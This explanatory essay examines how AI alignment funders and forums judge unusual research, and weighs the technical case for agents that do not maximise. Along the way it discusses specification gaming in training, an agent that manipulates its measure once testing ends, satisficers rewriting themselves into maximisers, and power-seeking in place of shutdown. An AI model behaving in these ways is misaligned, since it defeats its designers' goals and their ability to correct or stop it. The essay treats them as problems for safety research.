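# How Funders, Forums and Mentorship Programmes Decide Which Unusual AI Alignment Research Gets Done

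## Who decides, and how groupthink could be told from quality filtering

AI alignment is a field of research, mostly within computer science, on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, adds that the systems should do no harm and that people should remain able to oversee and control them. A system that fails at this is "misaligned". Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the danger that such a system might pursue goals nobody gave it and harm people in the process. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep working as systems grow more capable, and researchers are pursuing very different ones.

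An alignment agenda is a research bet that people have pursued for long enough that it has its own problems and methods. Examples include studying the internals of language models, testing whether models deceive their operators, and working out in theory how an ideal agent ought to choose. An agenda is heterodox if most funders and senior researchers of its time do not share its assumptions or methods. Proponents of one heterodox agenda reject the usual picture of an AI agent as a maximiser, which picks the action with the highest expected value of some objective. They want agents that do something else, such as stopping at "good enough" or aiming for a target range, and they call such designs neglected.

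Few people may fund or study an unusual idea for two quite different reasons. Competent people may have assessed it and found it unlikely to work or to matter, which is quality filtering. Or the people who decide may share a background and a habit of agreeing with each other, so that the idea never got an independent assessment, which is groupthink. Extra money for such work would mostly be wasted in the first case, but could achieve a lot relative to its cost in the second.

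### Money, readers and recruits

An agenda has to pass three gates: somebody must pay for it, somebody must read it, and somebody must join it.

Private donors matter more in alignment research than in most sciences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that American federal agencies have little interest in the field, so most organisations turn to donors who worry about advanced AI, many of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. The figures below are estimates from public information and cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training.

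| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | no public count | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | no public count | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
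| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | no public count | no estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $3 million | no public count | closed in August |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | none | $20 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough. Some dollars are counted twice because funders give to each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, and only about 86 per cent of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* counts a narrower set of programmes and gives totals of $168 million in 2024, $351 million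 in 2025 and more than $1 billion in 2026. Using the $351 million figure in the table still gives a 2025 share of about 70 per cent. Governments have also begun to contribute. The UK institute's Alignment Project has £27 million from public and private backers and has announced its first 60 grants.

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This could help an unusual proposal, since two enthusiasts can approve it without persuading a committee, but two people with the same blind spot are also enough to reject it.

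A research agenda also needs readers and new researchers. Much alignment research appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and may never reach a journal. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must win "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Newcomers usually enter the field through programmes that pair them with a mentor. Applications to the best known of these, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Researchers whose agenda has no mentor in such a programme must recruit young researchers some other way.

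Some of these gatekeepers fund others, and some share people. Coefficient Giving funds MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS in 2025 and $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, also made grants for the LTFF and in 2026 started Lightcone Commons, a new way of distributing grants. These ties are not sinister in a small field, but a researcher rejected by one gatekeeper probably reaches the next with less time to write and fewer people to vouch for the work.

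### What Janis meant, and what is left of it

The psychologist Irving Janis gave "groupthink" its present meaning in the early 1970s. He had studied American foreign-policy disasters, especially the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and wanted to explain how able advisers had agreed to a bad plan. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and explain away warnings from outside.

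*Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, a study of emotion in groups, summarises the conditions that Janis said lead to groupthink: strong cohesion and loyalty, insulation from qualified people whom the group regards as outsiders, no settled procedure for checking information, and stress from an external threat. The alignment community fits this list well. Its members cluster in a few cities, many are friends or partners as well as colleagues, and many expect AI to transform or destroy human society within a decade.

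Fitting Janis's list is weaker evidence of groupthink than it seems, because the list has done badly in tests. Park's 1990 review found only sixteen empirical studies, and none had shown a significant main effect of cohesiveness, the condition Janis thought most important. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam using newer evidence, and concluded that both presidents had consulted outside experts more than Janis supposed. Insulation and similarity of background have held up better as predictors.

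That surviving part has a statistical core which needs no psychology of loyalty at all. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective decisions, describes groupthink as a loss of independence, which happens either because members have had similar experiences or because they adapt to each other's views. Their errors then correlate, and extra opinions stop helping. Say that *n* evaluators each judge a proposal with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

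σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If evaluators are independent (ρ = 0), this variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With ρ = 0.5 it never falls below half of σ², and ten evaluators reduce it only about as much as 1.8 independent ones would. People who learned the subject from the same dozen essays can make the same mistake even when each of them thinks hard, sincerely and alone.

Whether a refusal was correct does not show whether groupthink in this sense produced it, because a group can reject a bad idea out of conformity and an independent expert can reject a brilliant one. The two explanations differ in how the verdict was reached, which is what outsiders find hardest to see.

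### The accusation

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its makers did not intend. They write that most papers reporting scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon. They argue that people worried about a danger tend to over-read the evidence for it, which creates "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". The critics work at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself funds alignment research, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders. However, they do not measure this risk, and their subject is how researchers interpret experiments rather than who gets grants.

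Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, made a broader argument in late 2025 that covered all three gates. In its strongest form, the argument is that the same circle of donors pays the research groups, the training programmes and the individual researchers, that funders and funded live and work in a handful of buildings, and that people get in by being known. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just vetted applicants for a new team, told the outlet that taking on someone familiar is much easier, because a random applicant from the internet needs checking. On this account, strangers can lose out without anyone being dishonest or even prejudiced, because their proposals take longer to assess and time is short. Strangers are also the most likely source of unfamiliar assumptions.

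The article lists the claim that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong has endorsed over the years. In standard decision theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility. So if the charge is fair, the community's most widely read site took for granted that AIs will be maximisers, an assumption that non-maximising designs would violate.

There is also some evidence of uniformity in effective altruism, where much of the money comes from. In a 2019 survey 81 per cent of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judges acts by their results; among professional philosophers the figure was 23 per cent. (Perhaps the effective altruists are simply right. Agreement on its own cannot settle that.)

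Transformer's main example is weak support for its case because it concerns a popular agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, "misguided", and attributed it to the sentiments of the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and of associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, the field herds towards fashionable work, but it does not follow that it turns away good unfashionable work, though money spent on one is unavailable for the other. The article contains no example of a refused proposal. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which evidently funds some of its own critics, and this also counts slightly against the article's thesis.

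### The reply from a grantmaker

The best published answer comes from the LTFF, which made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, one of its grantmakers warned new donors that when a well-known project has no funding, there is often a reason, which other funders may already have found. Several of the examples are the sort of proposal that groupthink should have led funders to reject without reading.

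In one case, an academic sought money for promising-sounding work in a discipline that none of the fund's grantmakers knew. The grantmaker asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common in that subfield. In another, an applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from an academic perspective that is extremely rare in the field. An acquaintance from the general area judged that the applicant's published work lacked rigour by that area's own standards. Some other objections on the list concern past grants. The fund had paid the applicant before and got nothing, or got something mediocre, which the grantmaker thought might be the most common reason listed.

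So at least one gatekeeper sought outside expertise on unfamiliar ideas and found ordinary faults. This is strong evidence that some unusual proposals are weak for reasons unrelated to their unusualness. It is less clear how widely this applies. The grantmaker chose the examples partly because they were interesting, changed details and merged cases, so nobody can check them. The acquaintance in the second case did not know the applicant's specific subfield and was consulted because colleagues could vouch for them, so the assessment still relied on the same network. To their credit, the grantmaker also describes a mistake in the other direction (worries about an applicant that never materialised) and concedes that well-coordinated funders may make correlated errors.

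Other people dispute the premise that everyone in the field thinks alike. One researcher in *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*, an online discussion, doubted that the field was much of a monoculture because they had started working in it while disliking the approach of its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This is one person's experience, but they could not have entered the field if it were a strict monoculture.

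Even a funder with good judgement and no conformity could be too strict. Replying to the LTFF grantmaker, a commenter from Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, compared two styles of funding: picking a class of students, where every bad choice lowers the average, and backing start-ups, where one huge success makes up for all the failures. If one project in a hundred is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them nets +600. A careful funder who picks the ten best-looking projects may well miss the winner, if winners tend to look odd at first. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything nets −1,000, and careful filtering matters a lot. The commenter guessed that the first example is closer to the truth. If so, funders refuse too many strange proposals because their policy on risk is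 too cautious.

Some proposals are refused for reasons other than groupthink or low quality, and applicants cannot tell from the refusal letter which reason applied. In *Closing the LTFF*, the manager who announced the fund's end wrote that a meaningful share of the most exciting grants were legally complex or put the host charity's reputation at risk, and described gradually shaping what to consider around what the charity could handle. Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), now listed as a Coefficient Giving essay, that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue. It also called the two organisations "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, hoped that others would correct their blind spots, and admitted it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety work. Coefficient Giving expects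 to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because staff time is its main constraint.

### Five tests

The two explanations do make different predictions, and a patient observer could look for them.

| What to look at | Quality filtering predicts | Groupthink predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | Specific technical objections that hold up when others check them | Vague reasons, or reasons that assume what the proposal disputes |
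| Evaluators from different backgrounds | Similar verdicts | Verdicts that follow the evaluator's background |
| Insiders and outsiders with similar ideas | Similar treatment | Insiders do better |
| The idea's own backers, once they have money | They try it and drop it | They keep at it and make progress |
| Refused ideas, years later | Few succeed | A fair number succeed |

The reasons given for a rejection are the most direct evidence of whether it reflects groupthink or quality filtering, but also the easiest to misread. When asked publicly for their most common reasons for rejecting applications, LTFF managers mentioned cases where an applicant wanted to study a question using a method the manager did not find promising. A careful expert or someone repeating received opinion could give that reason. Distinguishing them requires a more specific objection, such as the scientist's remark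 that others were already doing the work. Even a precise technical objection can be circular if it relies on an assumption the applicant is disputing.

Agreement between evaluators is easier to observe, because one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), publishes the numbers. In its procedure, the S-process, evaluators state how much they value each extra dollar to a project, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Twelve evaluators in three groups took part in 2025, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists each group's recommendations separately. Two of the groups nearly agreed on Palisade Research, for which the Main Track recommended $477,000 and the Freedom Track $441,000. They differed widely on PIBBSS, which brings ideas from biology and the social sciences into alignment.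 The Main Track recommended $12,000 for it and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. They also differed widely on MIRI, at $46,000 and $1,561,000. The third group, the Fairness Track, recommended nothing for any of the three.

These sums reflect more than the evaluators' opinions of the work. Two of the six Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so the low figure there may reflect a conflict of interest. Nearly all the PIBBSS money was a pledge to match other people's donations, and the algorithm favoured applicants who accepted such pledges. The amounts also depend on how much weight Tallinn gave each evaluator. Even so, gaps this large suggest that an agenda's funding can depend on who happens to read the application. That counts against both the idea that the whole field thinks alike and the idea that quality is obvious.

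Comparing insiders with outsiders is difficult because insiders may really be better. They have had more practice, and reviewers can inspect their earlier work. A fair comparison would hold the idea and the skill constant and vary only the researcher's name, as some experiments on peer review in other sciences roughly do.

Whether an idea's own proponents stick with it is evidence that doesn't rely on gatekeepers' judgement. If they abandon it while they still have funding, they have presumably learned something about its merits. But people also leave for a salary or because nobody reads their work, and in those cases the gatekeepers have indirectly driven them out. Telling these cases apart depends largely on what people say when they leave and what they do next.

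A rejected idea's later success seldom settles whether groupthink or quality filtering led to the rejection. The Manifund commenter recalled that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had turned down Manifold, the commenter's own prediction-market company, before a small grants programme backed it. Any filter rejects some good ideas, so one such case shows little. The useful comparison is between ideas that were narrowly rejected and ideas that were narrowly accepted. This comparison is harder in alignment because ideas meant for machines far more capable than people cannot yet be properly tested. Until they can be, the people judging an idea's success are often the same people who judged the proposal.

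### The missing refusals

All of these tests require information about what funders refused and why, and funders publish very little of it. *Select examples of adverse selection* gives an LTFF grantmaker's reasons for this silence, which are mostly decent. Assessments contain private information, writing them up takes time, criticising a small applicant in public looks like bullying, and the prospect of public criticism would scare off good people. Another reason is that a published refusal can set off a cascade in which other funders copy the verdict. Keeping refusals private therefore helps other funders judge independently, which guards against groupthink, but it also makes groupthink nearly impossible to detect.

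The LTFF described decisions close to its threshold in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, but it fictionalised them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists only the projects it recommended, so the one good record of evaluators' disagreements omits the projects that every group valued at zero, which are the cases on which they agreed most completely. Without a list of refused applicants, nobody can compute how often outsiders fail or check ten years later what became of their ideas, and only backers who found money somewhere can show whether they would have persisted.

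Some rejected applicants speak publicly, but they are an unrepresentative sample, and they may hold back because they expect to apply again. Someone started *Criticism Thread*, an online invitation to criticise Open Philanthropy, after noticing how few specific criticisms of it had appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. There might have been so few because people were satisfied with Open Philanthropy or because they were wary of criticising it.

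The LTFF grantmaker set out four possible reasons a project might be unfunded when a newcomer finds it: other funders never looked at it, refused it for bad reasons, refused it for reasons that would not matter to the newcomer, or refused it for good reasons. It is also possible that nobody applied. Proponents who call an agenda neglected may well be right that it lacks money, but the lack of money doesn't show which of these explanations is true.

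## Agents that do not maximise: the designs and the technical case for and against them

A funder who refused to pay for research on non-maximising agents may have been right. Whether that is plausible depends on how the designs work and how serious the known objections are. Proponents have three main designs. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold, a quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a range of ordinary actions, and an aspiration-based agent tries to bring some quantity to a chosen value.

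### Why maximising an imperfect measure goes wrong

All three designs are answers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it to control something. For example, a paperclip factory is usually more valuable if it makes more paperclips, but a factory with an astronomically high output has probably consumed things its owner wanted more than paperclips.

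Machine learning has produced small examples of this. The philosopher David Thorstad retells two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the other, researchers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

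In general, an action's score is its true value plus an error. The error may be tiny on average over the actions people normally take, which is why the measure looked good. But a maximiser takes the action with the highest score, and an action can score very highly because it is very good or because its error is very large. The more options the agent can search, the more likely it is to find one with an enormous error.

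Suppose a firm has 10,000 possible trading plans, which its staff are equally likely to choose, and scores them by expected profit, ignoring harm to others. The plan with the highest expected profit would crash the market and cost everyone else $10 million, while the other 9,999 would do no harm. A plan picked at random has an expected hidden cost of $1,000, but a maximiser always picks the plan that crashes the market.

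A measure can fail even when an agent avoids extreme options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, also describes causal and adversarial failures. In a causal failure, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. For example, children in homes full of books get better marks, but posting books to every home may not raise marks. In an adversarial failure, somebody manipulates the measure, and has good reason to wait until the stakes are high. Optimising less hard makes extreme options unlikely, but it doesn't make the measure a cause of the goal, and a manipulator may wait until testing is over to act.

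The obvious alternative is to keep maximising and repair the measure, but finding its errors can take many samples. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies training a model on a stand-in for the real objective. It proves that if developers look for *K* separate kinds of bad output by labelling random samples, finding all of them takes on the order of *K* log *K* samples, even if every sample is bad. With 100 equally common kinds, the average is about 519 samples. Most real samples are harmless, so the real number is far higher, and nobody knows *K* in advance. This makes a decent case for designs that tolerate errors in the measure.

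### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people settle for an option that is good enough. An AI agent that satisfices accepts any option whose score is at least some threshold *t*. The score is usually expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are.

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips. It meets the target once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since the expected number is then nine. It has no reason to turn the planet into paperclips or to keep recounting the ones it has forever.

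The satisficing rule leaves most of the agent's behaviour open. Making ten paperclips is acceptable, and so is making 10⁵⁰. A satisficer's safety therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable options, which the definition doesn't specify.

What the threshold applies to also matters. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so an agent that wants an expected nine should be satisfied with it. Capping the score at nine paperclips avoids this absurd result, because the gamble is then worth almost nothing. But an agent that maximises a capped score is still a maximiser, and it can always become slightly more certain that it has nine paperclips.

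### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer fills the gap by saying exactly how to choose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, presents it as a way of making satisficing precise. The designer needs a trusted distribution of actions, γ, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, each with its probability. The agent then

1. ranks the actions by expected utility,
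2. keeps the best ones until they make up a share *q* of the total probability, and
3. draws one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution γ. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that γ includes.

This rule comes with a guarantee. Step 3 scales up the probabilities of the surviving actions by 1/*q* so that they add up to one, and every other action gets zero. No action is therefore more than 1/*q* times as likely as under γ. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of action *a*, and costs are never negative, then

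expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of γ.

The designer doesn't need to foresee the harm when writing the utility function, provided that ordinary behaviour seldom causes it.

For the trading firm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 draws at random from the 100 most profitable plans. It picks the plan that causes the crash one time in a hundred, so its expected hidden cost is $100,000. That is 100 times the $1,000 expected from a random plan, which is the most the guarantee allows. The maximiser's expected cost is 100 times the quantilizer's. Raising *q* to 0.1 lowers the quantilizer's expected cost to $10,000, but the plans it picks are less profitable on average. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

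Whether a factor of 100 is acceptable depends on the risk it multiplies. Suppose human staff would cause an irreversible disaster in one decision out of a million. With *q* = 0.01, the upper limit on that rate becomes one in 10,000, so a system that makes a thousand decisions a day could cause an average of one disaster every ten days. To choose *q* sensibly, the designer needs some estimate of how harmful the trusted distribution is, and *Embedded Agency* raises the reasonable question of where this estimate would come from.

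Quantilizing is riskier over long sequences of actions. If the agent quantilizes afresh at each step, each step can multiply the probability of an unusual move by 1/*q*, and these factors compound. With *q* = 0.1, a harm that takes ten particular moves in a row can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing once over entire plans avoids the compounding, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. MIRI concedes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

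The trusted distribution, γ, may also be untrustworthy. One example in the discussion under Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) is a school that hires teachers by a performance metric. Quantilizing works best if the pool contains a fixed, limited amount of fake performance, but there is no such limit if the teachers all exploit the metric as far as they can. People can also defeat the safety guarantee without noticing. If most of what a quantilizer does is dull, its operators will probably rerun it until it does something interesting, and safety then depends on how safe the *interesting* actions in γ are.

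### Aspiration-based agents

Both designs above still rank options on a scale where more is better. SatisfIA, a volunteer-run research project on non-maximising agents, drops this assumption. Its agents track a quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the number of apples in a kitchen, and try to make its expected final value equal to a target.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, set out the simplest version. The agent has a model of its task that gives the probability of each result of each action. Before it starts, it works out the lowest and highest expected total still achievable from each situation and after each action. These two numbers form a feasibility interval. At every step the agent then does the following:

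1. For each available action, it moves the current target to the nearest point in that action's feasibility interval. This is the action's own target.
2. It picks one action whose own target is at or below the current target, and one whose own target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and passes the target forward. The new target sits at the same relative position in the new situation's interval as the old one did in the action's interval.

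If the lower of the two action targets is *L*, the upper is *U* and the current target is *E*, the upper action gets probability (*E* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*).

Their example is a household robot that goes out to buy apples. At the market it can buy either one or two packs of three apples. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there two times out of three, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing.

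| First action | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Say the target is 2.5 apples, and the robot happens to consider walking to the market and staying at home. The closest it can get to 2.5 is 3 apples if it walks and 0 if it stays at home, so it walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6. If it walks, its target at the market is 3 and it buys one pack. The expected number of apples is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

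Public transport also works. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up the interval from 2 to 4, so the robot can take the bus without randomising. If it reaches the market, the interval there runs from 3 to 6, and its new target, also a quarter of the way up, is 3.75. It meets this target by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The higher target offsets the one-in-three chance that the robot never arrives, so the overall expectation is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

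The robot can reach a target of 3.5 apples either by walking or by taking the bus, and it may toss a fair coin to choose between them. If it walks, the target stays at 3.5 and the robot buys a second pack with probability 1/6. If it takes the bus and arrives, the target rises to 5.25 and the robot buys a second pack with probability 3/4.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this always works if the model is correct, the task must end after a limited number of steps, and the first target is feasible. They work backwards from the end of the task. The random choice in step 3 is designed to give the right average, and the rescaling in step 4 preserves that average because the rescaling is linear.

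A target alone does not make an agent safe, though. A much cruder way to get 2.5 apples on average is to maximise apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise minimise them. An agent meant to restore the pre-industrial temperature could likewise hit its target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, which would be catastrophic. The three ways of getting 2.5 apples differ a lot in how predictable they are.

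| Method | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise or minimise throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |
| Mix walking and staying at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |

The safety case for agents that aim at a target is that very many policies hit a given target, so the designer can choose among them on other grounds, such as low variance or little disturbance to the surroundings. Maximising a score leaves less choice, because usually only one policy, or a few, will do it.

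*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities and from a single target to a set of acceptable ones. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With *d* quantities, the algorithm looks for *d* + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the acceptable set. For two quantities, these totals form a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the three policies. At each step, the agent picks one action freely, on safety or other grounds, and adds others that pull the average back towards the target. It then chooses randomly among them, making the free choice as likely as it can.

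Dima and colleagues also suggest measures for making the free choice. One is "disordering potential", which captures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action still open to the agent. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. They advise against fully minimising any of these measures, because safety measures are as subject to Goodhart's law as any others. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

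Their experiments tested how hard it is to find the reference policies in randomly generated tree-shaped worlds, with two actions per step, two possible results per action and random probabilities. The number of policies the search had to try grew roughly in proportion to *d*. The researchers could not prove that this always holds, but they showed that even a search in random directions would need 2*d* + 1 tries on average, or seven for three quantities. A rival method that learns by trial and error may need on the order of 1/ε² rounds of learning to get within ε of the target. This is encouraging about the amount of computing needed, but it is not evidence about whether the agents behave more safely than maximisers.

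### Would they turn into maximisers, or build them?

Armstrong's 2011 objection to satisficers is probably the best known. A maximiser always does at least as well as a satisficer with the same utility function. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code can therefore clear its threshold easily by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser work out the details. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to forbid every version of this trick.

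A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer's *only* acceptable option is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

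One reply in the same thread was that Sally has no reason to change if staying a satisficer already meets the threshold. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser is itself an act that meets the threshold, while carrying on as before may not. Another reply was that if she chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it, she can plan to refuse the nine, although she then acts as a maximiser would on that occasion. Another commenter thought self-modification was a distraction and that the real danger was a satisficer that builds a maximising helper, gets its paperclips and leaves the helper running.

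I find the objection convincing against satisficers as Armstrong defines them, but mostly because their rule leaves the choice among acceptable options open. 

The objection that an agent might build a maximiser has much less force against a quantilizer. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer draws its action from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution, γ. If γ reflects what people would do, and they would build a maximiser in a case like this with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so with probability at most one in 10,000. This reply weakens if γ comes from programmers, who write optimising software all the time.

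An aspiration-based agent has less reason to hand its task to a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the target. It could still combine a maximiser with a minimiser, as in the climate example, and only the safety measures guard against this. The SatisfIA team acknowledges that its rules do not yet cover an agent that gets others to maximise, and has postponed the question.

### Would they seek power anyway?

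Alex Turner raised a different problem in 2021. Turner and colleagues had already proved a theorem about agents that act optimally. Thorstad's account of it uses an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down. Shutdown leads to one state for ever, while each room leaves several futures open. If any set of values is shuffled among the possible states in every possible way, entering a room is the best choice in at least as many cases as shutdown, because the rooms contain more states that could receive the highest value.

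Turner then showed that the tendency to seek power depends little on optimality. Suppose a robot can have a cherry without effort, or can have a banana or an apple if it first gains some power. For every utility function that makes a satisficer favour the cherry, swapping the fruits' utilities gives at least two that make it favour one of the other fruits. The same holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utility of plans, including rules designed to hit a target, such as choosing plans whose expected utility is exactly 1. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner's later summary, lists satisficers among the designs covered, along with quantilizers that treat all plans as equally likely.

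The result doesn't cover rules with a built-in bias towards ordinary behaviour, such as imitating people. A quantilizer whose trusted distribution comes from cautious human behaviour has this bias. An aspiration-based agent can get it from its safety measures. Of these, disordering potential looks especially suitable, since it penalises having many courses of action open, which is roughly the definition of power in Turner's theorem. But then the protection comes from the safety measures, and giving up maximisation only allows them to be used.

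Researchers also disagree about randomness. Dima and colleagues argue that a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Turner distinguishes random actions from random outcomes. In Pac-Man, a player who moves at random soon gets eaten, but a player who picks a random final state and steers towards it usually has to survive the first level. An aspiration-based agent falls in between because it picks single actions partly at random while steering towards a total. Only experiments could show which of the two players it resembles more.

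Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind predict behaviour at all, because an agent acts on the values it has, whatever the shuffled versions of those values would favour. Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled agents go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Turner would presumably answer that the count concerns designers' mistakes, since a bad specification is more likely if there are many more ways to specify a goal badly than well. Turner concedes, however, that the theorems don't account for how people specify goals in practice.

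Thorstad's criticism helps the case for non-maximising designs by weakening the argument that satisficers seek power. But it also hurts that case, because it weakens the argument about maximisers in the same way, and fear of maximisers is the main reason to want an alternative.

### Is every consistent agent a maximiser anyway?

Some critics argue that a competent agent that doesn't maximise is impossible, so the only useful question is what an agent maximises. Their argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks these conditions may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

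Jobst Heitzig, who leads SatisfIA, replies that this confuses a description with a mechanism. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for the program's actual output and 0 for every other output. The program "maximises" this function, but nothing inside it searched for a maximum. Goodhart's law is a problem for agents that search hard for high scores on a flawed measure, and defining a function afterwards doesn't make the program do such a search.

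The apple-buying robot also breaks the consistency conditions in a harmless way. With a target of 2.5, it prefers a lottery between three apples and none to either outcome for certain. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about the number of apples can never strictly prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. Whether anyone could exploit the robot depends on whether it would accept every trade its preferences seem to allow, and a designer doesn't have to build it that way. So the theorem doesn't show that the designs are impossible, though a proposal should explain why the inconsistency is harmless in its task.

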